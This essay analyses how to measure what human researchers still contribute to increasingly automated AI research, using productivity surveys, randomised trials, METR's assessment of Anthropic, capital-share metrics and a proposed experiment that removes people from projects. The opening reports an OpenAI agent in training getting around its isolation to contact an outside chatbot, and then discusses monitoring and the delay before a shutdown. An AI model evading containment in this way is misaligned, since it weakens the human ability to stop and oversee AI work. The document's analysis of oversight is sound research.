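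The second argument is persuasive only if she can stop the work in time. 日本時事新聞 reports that on September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job kept running for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, so people clearly had the power to stop the research, but that power did little to limit what the agent could do in those first hours.

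OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that now halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts it if the system itself fails. This removes most of the delay between deciding and stopping, but people still need time to decide. OpenAI has automated some of those decisions too. If its monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, the training job stops automatically, and people must then decide whether it may restart.

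The power to stop research gives only crude control over it. Someone who can reject a new model but can't specify changes may have to choose between accepting it as it is and having no new model. They have more influence if they can also demand another test, delay the release or replace the agents' goal.

Human sign-off matters more as automation advances. Once the retained rate is close to 1, the work would continue at nearly the same pace if researchers went home, so people can stop it only if someone has the authority to do so and a working off switch.

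## Measuring what human researchers still add

Nobody has published a measurement of how much an AI company's progress would fall if its people stepped back. Companies do publish figures on how much AI helps their researchers, but these don't show how much the researchers still contribute.

Suppose a company's people would make 10 points of progress a month without AI, its AI would make 30 without people, and together they make 100. Progress would fall by 70% if the people left and by 90% if the AI disappeared. AI multiplies what the people achieve by ten, but that doesn't mean they contribute only a tenth of the progress.

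The tenfold figure compares people and AI working together with people working alone, so it doesn't depend on how much AI could do by itself. The table varies only how much AI could do by itself.

| Progress by AI alone | AI's boost to people | Loss without people | Loss without AI | Shapley credit for people | Shapley credit for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times | 100% | 90% | 55 | 45 |
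| 30 | 10 times | 70% | 90% | 40 | 60 |
| 95 | 10 times | 5% | 90% | 7.5 | 92.5 |

The last two columns use Shapley values, which credit each party with the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. In the middle row, people add 10 if they come first and 70 if they come second, for an average of 40. AI adds 30 if it comes first and 90 if it comes second, for an average of 60.

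The Shapley credits always add up to the total, unlike the losses, but they depend on who counts as a party. If chips count as a third party, without which nobody makes any progress, people's credit in the middle row drops from 40 to 25, even though everyone works as before. AI gets 35 and the chips get 40. The loss is a better guide to whether the company could do without its people.

To fill in a row, a company needs to know its pace with both people and AI, its pace without AI, and its pace without people. It can observe its pace with both. Most published evidence is about the pace without AI, and hardly any is about the pace without people.

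### Rating tasks one by one

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research is done by AI. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks, and Claude rated most of them. Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). People still supervise that work, and Anthropic counts none of it as fully autonomous.

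If the sample was random, it was large enough that chance should move the 26% by less than one percentage point either way. Errors in the ratings are a bigger concern because Claude was mostly judging its own work. But the February figure could not have been so low if Claude often mistook human-led tasks for its own. If Anthropic used the same method both times, most of the rise is probably real.

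Overlooking the work researchers do before they make a request is a subtler error, and it could grow as agents do more. The records of a task may show a two-line request followed by five hours of work by an agent, but not that a researcher spent the morning working out what to request.

The share of tasks led by AI can also rise without people doing any less. Suppose people led 100 tasks a week in February and agents led none. Agents now lead 35 small tasks a week that nobody would have bothered with before. AI's share has risen to 26% (35 of 135), but people still lead the same 100 tasks. Some AI use does add work in this way. In a 2025 Anthropic survey, staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done.

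*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a forecast by the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that AI will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and could plausibly near full automation by the end of that year. The first prediction is a straightforward extrapolation, but the second assumes that supervision will disappear too. The index has no trend for that because the fully autonomous share has stayed at zero.

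### Counting hours, code and interventions

OpenAI measures how long its agents run. Before June 2026, the agents in its research organisation put in less time than the people did. In mid-August, they put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday. One agent running around the clock puts in three eight-hour workdays a day, so this figure doesn't necessarily amount to three extra colleagues for each researcher. The measure would also count time spent repeating a failing command the same as time spent testing a good idea.

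OpenAI also found that experiments per researcher reached a record in August. But the company had far more chips than in 2025, and researchers with more chips would run more experiments even without agents.

Counts of code have similar problems. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic considers this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. METR (2026) tried to work out what it implies for research as a whole. One of its models multiplies code by other work, giving each a weight equal to the share of time it took before AI:

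research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If coding used to take half of researchers' time and their other work hasn't changed, eight times as much code yields √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. All of METR's models gave more than a twofold increase. These results depend on each line being as useful as before. If half of the new code is padding, the amount of useful code has risen only fourfold, and the square-root formula gives exactly twice as much research.

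OpenAI's data on interventions come closer to measuring what people add, because they record people helping agents. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person and whether the agent succeeded. Among successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours, more than half included at least one human intervention.

It is hard to know how many tasks would have succeeded without human intervention. Imagine that 100 tasks succeeded, 55 of them with an intervention. Without people, anywhere from 45 to all 100 would have succeeded, depending on how many of the interventions were essential. Rescuing a doomed experiment and changing the colours on a chart would each count as one intervention. This measure also leaves out failures, tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, and the work of choosing the task.

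A less prominent observation in the same report, that OpenAI researchers now use human-run technical help less, may be more informative. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted less in a main internal channel for technical help, and OpenAI doesn't know of any other human-run channel that took up the difference. People have partly withdrawn from this one job, though not as a planned experiment, and research has apparently not suffered. This is evidence about what people contribute, which the 3.1 workdays are not, though it doesn't prove that agents give equally good advice.

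### Asking the staff

Anthropic polled 130 employees on Slack about how much AI increased their output. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of four times as much output. Ryan Greenblatt complained in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that nobody outside the company could tell what this result meant.

A claim that AI makes researchers four times faster could mean that AI is as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. It could mean that AI is as useful as having four times as many employees, which is much less useful because a larger staff has to coordinate. Or it could mean only that last week's work would have taken four weeks without AI. Greenblatt also distinguishes all of these from the fraction of the work that AI does. An AI that does 90% of the work may be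 far less useful than a tenfold increase in everyone's speed.

On the first meaning, Greenblatt estimated the effect on AI progress with a simple formula. If L is how many times as fast people work, and compute for experiments stays the same, then

pace of AI progress = ⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓

The second term accounts for the roughly one third of progress that comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. If researchers worked four times as fast, progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. Greenblatt thought the true value of L was closer to 1.55, which would make progress about 1.2 times as fast.

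Anthropic said that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. By Greenblatt's formula, an L of about 5.3 is enough to double the pace, and an L of 40 would make progress more than five times as fast. The formula's exponent of 0.55 is a guess, and Greenblatt considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Still, the fourfold figure and Anthropic's claim about doubling probably use "uplift" in different senses.

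METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking separately how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable it made their work. A researcher who uses AI to build a dashboard in ten minutes may have saved a day, but the dashboard may add little to the project. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. The median gain in value was between 1.4-fold and twofold across three versions of the value question.

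Even the lower figures may be too high. METR looked at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two of the questions about value. It could see the public output of two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged such gains in the past. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may have been overrepresented.

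Anthropic's surveys had more basic problems. The surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, and METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR recommended larger samples and more detailed answer options. In its later survey work, it suggested asking managers about their teams, since managers may judge the value of the work more accurately than the people doing it.

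In all these surveys, respondents estimate how much people would lose without AI. A company could easily ask the reverse, for example by having managers estimate how much their team's agents would have achieved last month if the whole team had been on holiday. These estimates might be no more accurate than the current ones, but they would at least be about what human researchers still add.

### Trials that take AI away

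Randomised trials don't depend on people's impressions. In the first half of 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed the tasks they planned to do, and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). On average, the developers overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points. The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest because it concerned early-2025 tools, but the size of the misjudgement is still a good reason to be careful with surveys.

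METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% among the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and by an estimated 4% among the 47 newcomers. Both confidence intervals ran from a sizeable speed-up to a 9% slowdown, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

METR doesn't trust either number, because too many developers refused to work without AI. Some wouldn't join a study that might bar them from using it on half of their tasks, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks on which METR had ruled out AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Since the missing tasks are the ones where AI would have helped most, the trial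 probably understates its benefit.

The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalled holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI.

Trials that withhold AI become harder to run as AI becomes more useful, while trials that withhold human help should become easier because agents will need less of it. METR has listed several ways to improve its own trials, such as running shorter and better-paid experiments or giving everyone the same tasks, but the trials would still measure what AI adds to people.

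### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outside evaluators can ask whether the whole company is moving faster, instead of adding up individual tasks. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

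METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The main public evidence for this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

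Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress. With unreleased internal models included, the acceleration looks more sustained.

METR also had to explain why the estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from other developers. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The first explanation would weaken the case for a doubling, but the public evidence doesn't show which is right.

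A doubling of the pace could have causes other than AI. METR (2026) had noted earlier that attributing progress to AI also requires estimating what people and training compute contributed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, in the Anthropic assessment, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the doubling.

METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in Anthropic's pace of research, not 80% of the research itself. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2, so Anthropic would keep about 60% of its progress, assuming its engineers could still work as they used to. The estimate doesn't determine how much progress Anthropic would keep without people, which could be almost none or almost all of it.

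According to Globaia, METR also concluded that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers saw "signs of life". If this means that AI alone would keep well under 60% of the present pace, losing the people would slow Anthropic more than losing the AI, and the company is still short of parity.

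Anthropic said it made the redactions because the evidence could help other AI developers. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. So people might still disagree even if they could see all of it.

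The public version of Anthropic's August report stated that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The estimates are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, but Anthropic's own threshold requires a doubling.

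### What spending on chips and wages can show

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research, and recommended using them together because none is reliable alone. Some, such as tests of AI's research ability, trials that compare people with AI, and staff surveys, resemble the evidence above. Others would use records that companies already have or could easily keep of the number of researchers, how they spend their time, what compute is used for, and what permissions AI systems have.

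Several metrics concern how well people oversee the work. A company could record how often it uses AI in high-stakes decisions, how often AI evades its controls, and how many past errors its reviewers missed. Chan and colleagues would consider it a serious warning if AI made more of the important decisions while reviewers missed more of its mistakes.

How researchers spend their time is probably the best of these measures for finding out what people still contribute. If they spend half as long on coding as last year and twice as long on choosing experiments, the company at least knows which human work to study next. But as with planning, the hours don't show what the work is worth.

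The *capital share* is the part of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, rather than labour. It is easy to calculate from a company's accounts, and Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect it confidentially. If agents replace researchers, a company should spend more on chips to run them and less on wages, so its capital share should rise.

The capital share can also rise for reasons unrelated to automation. A company that spends $4 billion a year on chips and $1 billion on wages has a capital share of 80%. If it triples its spending on chips to train a larger model, its capital share rises to 92%, even if the same people design the model the same way as before.

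Even when the extra chips run agents that do research, a falling wage share doesn't necessarily mean that people contribute less. In the earlier formula, output is (0.5√H + 0.5√A)², where H is human labour and A is machine labour. If H is 1 and the company pays people their marginal product, wages fall from 25% of output when A is 9 to 9% when A is 100.

| | A = 9 | A = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 4 | 30.25 |
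| Wages as a share of output | 25% | 9% |
| Output lost if people leave | 1.75 | 5.25 |
| Loss as a share of output | 44% | 17% |

The wage share falls by almost two thirds while the amount of progress that depends on people triples. That amount shrinks as a percentage of total progress, so people's contribution could fairly be called smaller in that sense. But if some essential task needs a person, even the percentage doesn't shrink. For example, the technician who restarts the automated laboratory could be indispensable while accounting for a tiny share of its spending.

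A company's accounts may also hide outsourced human work, so a comparison of capital shares over time would have to count suppliers' labour as labour.

### An experiment that takes people away

None of these methods shows what agents achieve when they work for weeks without human help. Anthropic compared suggested next steps but did not carry them out. A company could get much better evidence by withholding human input from some of its real projects and comparing them with similar projects that continue as usual.

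Managers would nominate projects, then sort them into pairs with the same type of problem, expected length and compute budget. In each pair, a coin toss would decide which project lost its people for a set period, perhaps a week, a month or three months. Managers could not withdraw a project after the toss, because they would otherwise protect the projects they cared about most, much as METR's developers held back tasks. For the same reason, a project that agents abandoned would score zero instead of being dropped from the results.

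Both projects in a pair would get the same compute, including any chips agents needed to do the absent people's work. Safety staff could still watch both projects and halt either one, but they couldn't give advice. A halted project would keep whatever it had achieved by then.

Researchers from elsewhere in the company would score the results without knowing which projects included human researchers. They could probably recognise an agent's writing, so one agent would first rewrite all the reports in the same style. Someone would also rerun the main experiment from each project, since a confident report of a false result might otherwise score well.

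The retained rate for that kind of work and length of time would be the average score of the unattended projects divided by the average score of the others. The company could compare results for different lengths of time to see how quickly agents go off course. It could also withhold one kind of help at a time, such as review or the choice of the next experiment, to find out which matters most. Some projects could have people but no AI. These would supply the last number needed for the Shapley credit, though it might be hard to find anyone willing to work on them.

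The number of projects needed depends on how small a difference the company wants to detect. Suppose scores typically vary by half their average. To have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 25%, which is Cotra's limit, the company would need about 63 projects in each group. Matching that removed half the variation would reduce this to about 32 pairs, which a large AI company could manage. Detecting a loss of 5% would take 25 times as many projects. Such an experiment could therefore show that a company was well short of full automation by Cotra's standard, but it could hardly show that people added nothing.

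The estimate would probably be too high as a prediction of what would happen if everyone left, because agents in an unattended project could still use code that people elsewhere had repaired, and read about ideas they had tried. This help would stop if people left the whole company. The experimenters could cut the unattended projects off from it, but then some of the loss might come from the isolation.

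The experiment would also provide little evidence about agents' ability to set the research agenda, because people would have chosen every project in it. To test that ability, the company could let agents decide how to use 5% of its compute for a year and compare the results with those from another 5% that people controlled. But a year of work would yield only one comparison, and its result could be due to luck.

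A small experiment would also miss most rare failures. If one unattended project in a thousand ended in disaster, an experiment with 32 unattended projects would have about a 3% chance of including a disaster.

Slow decay is even harder to detect. A three-month experiment, like a short removal test, could end while the agents were still relying on plans people had made. A two-year experiment might reveal the decay, but the company would have replaced the agents it was testing several times before the experiment finished.
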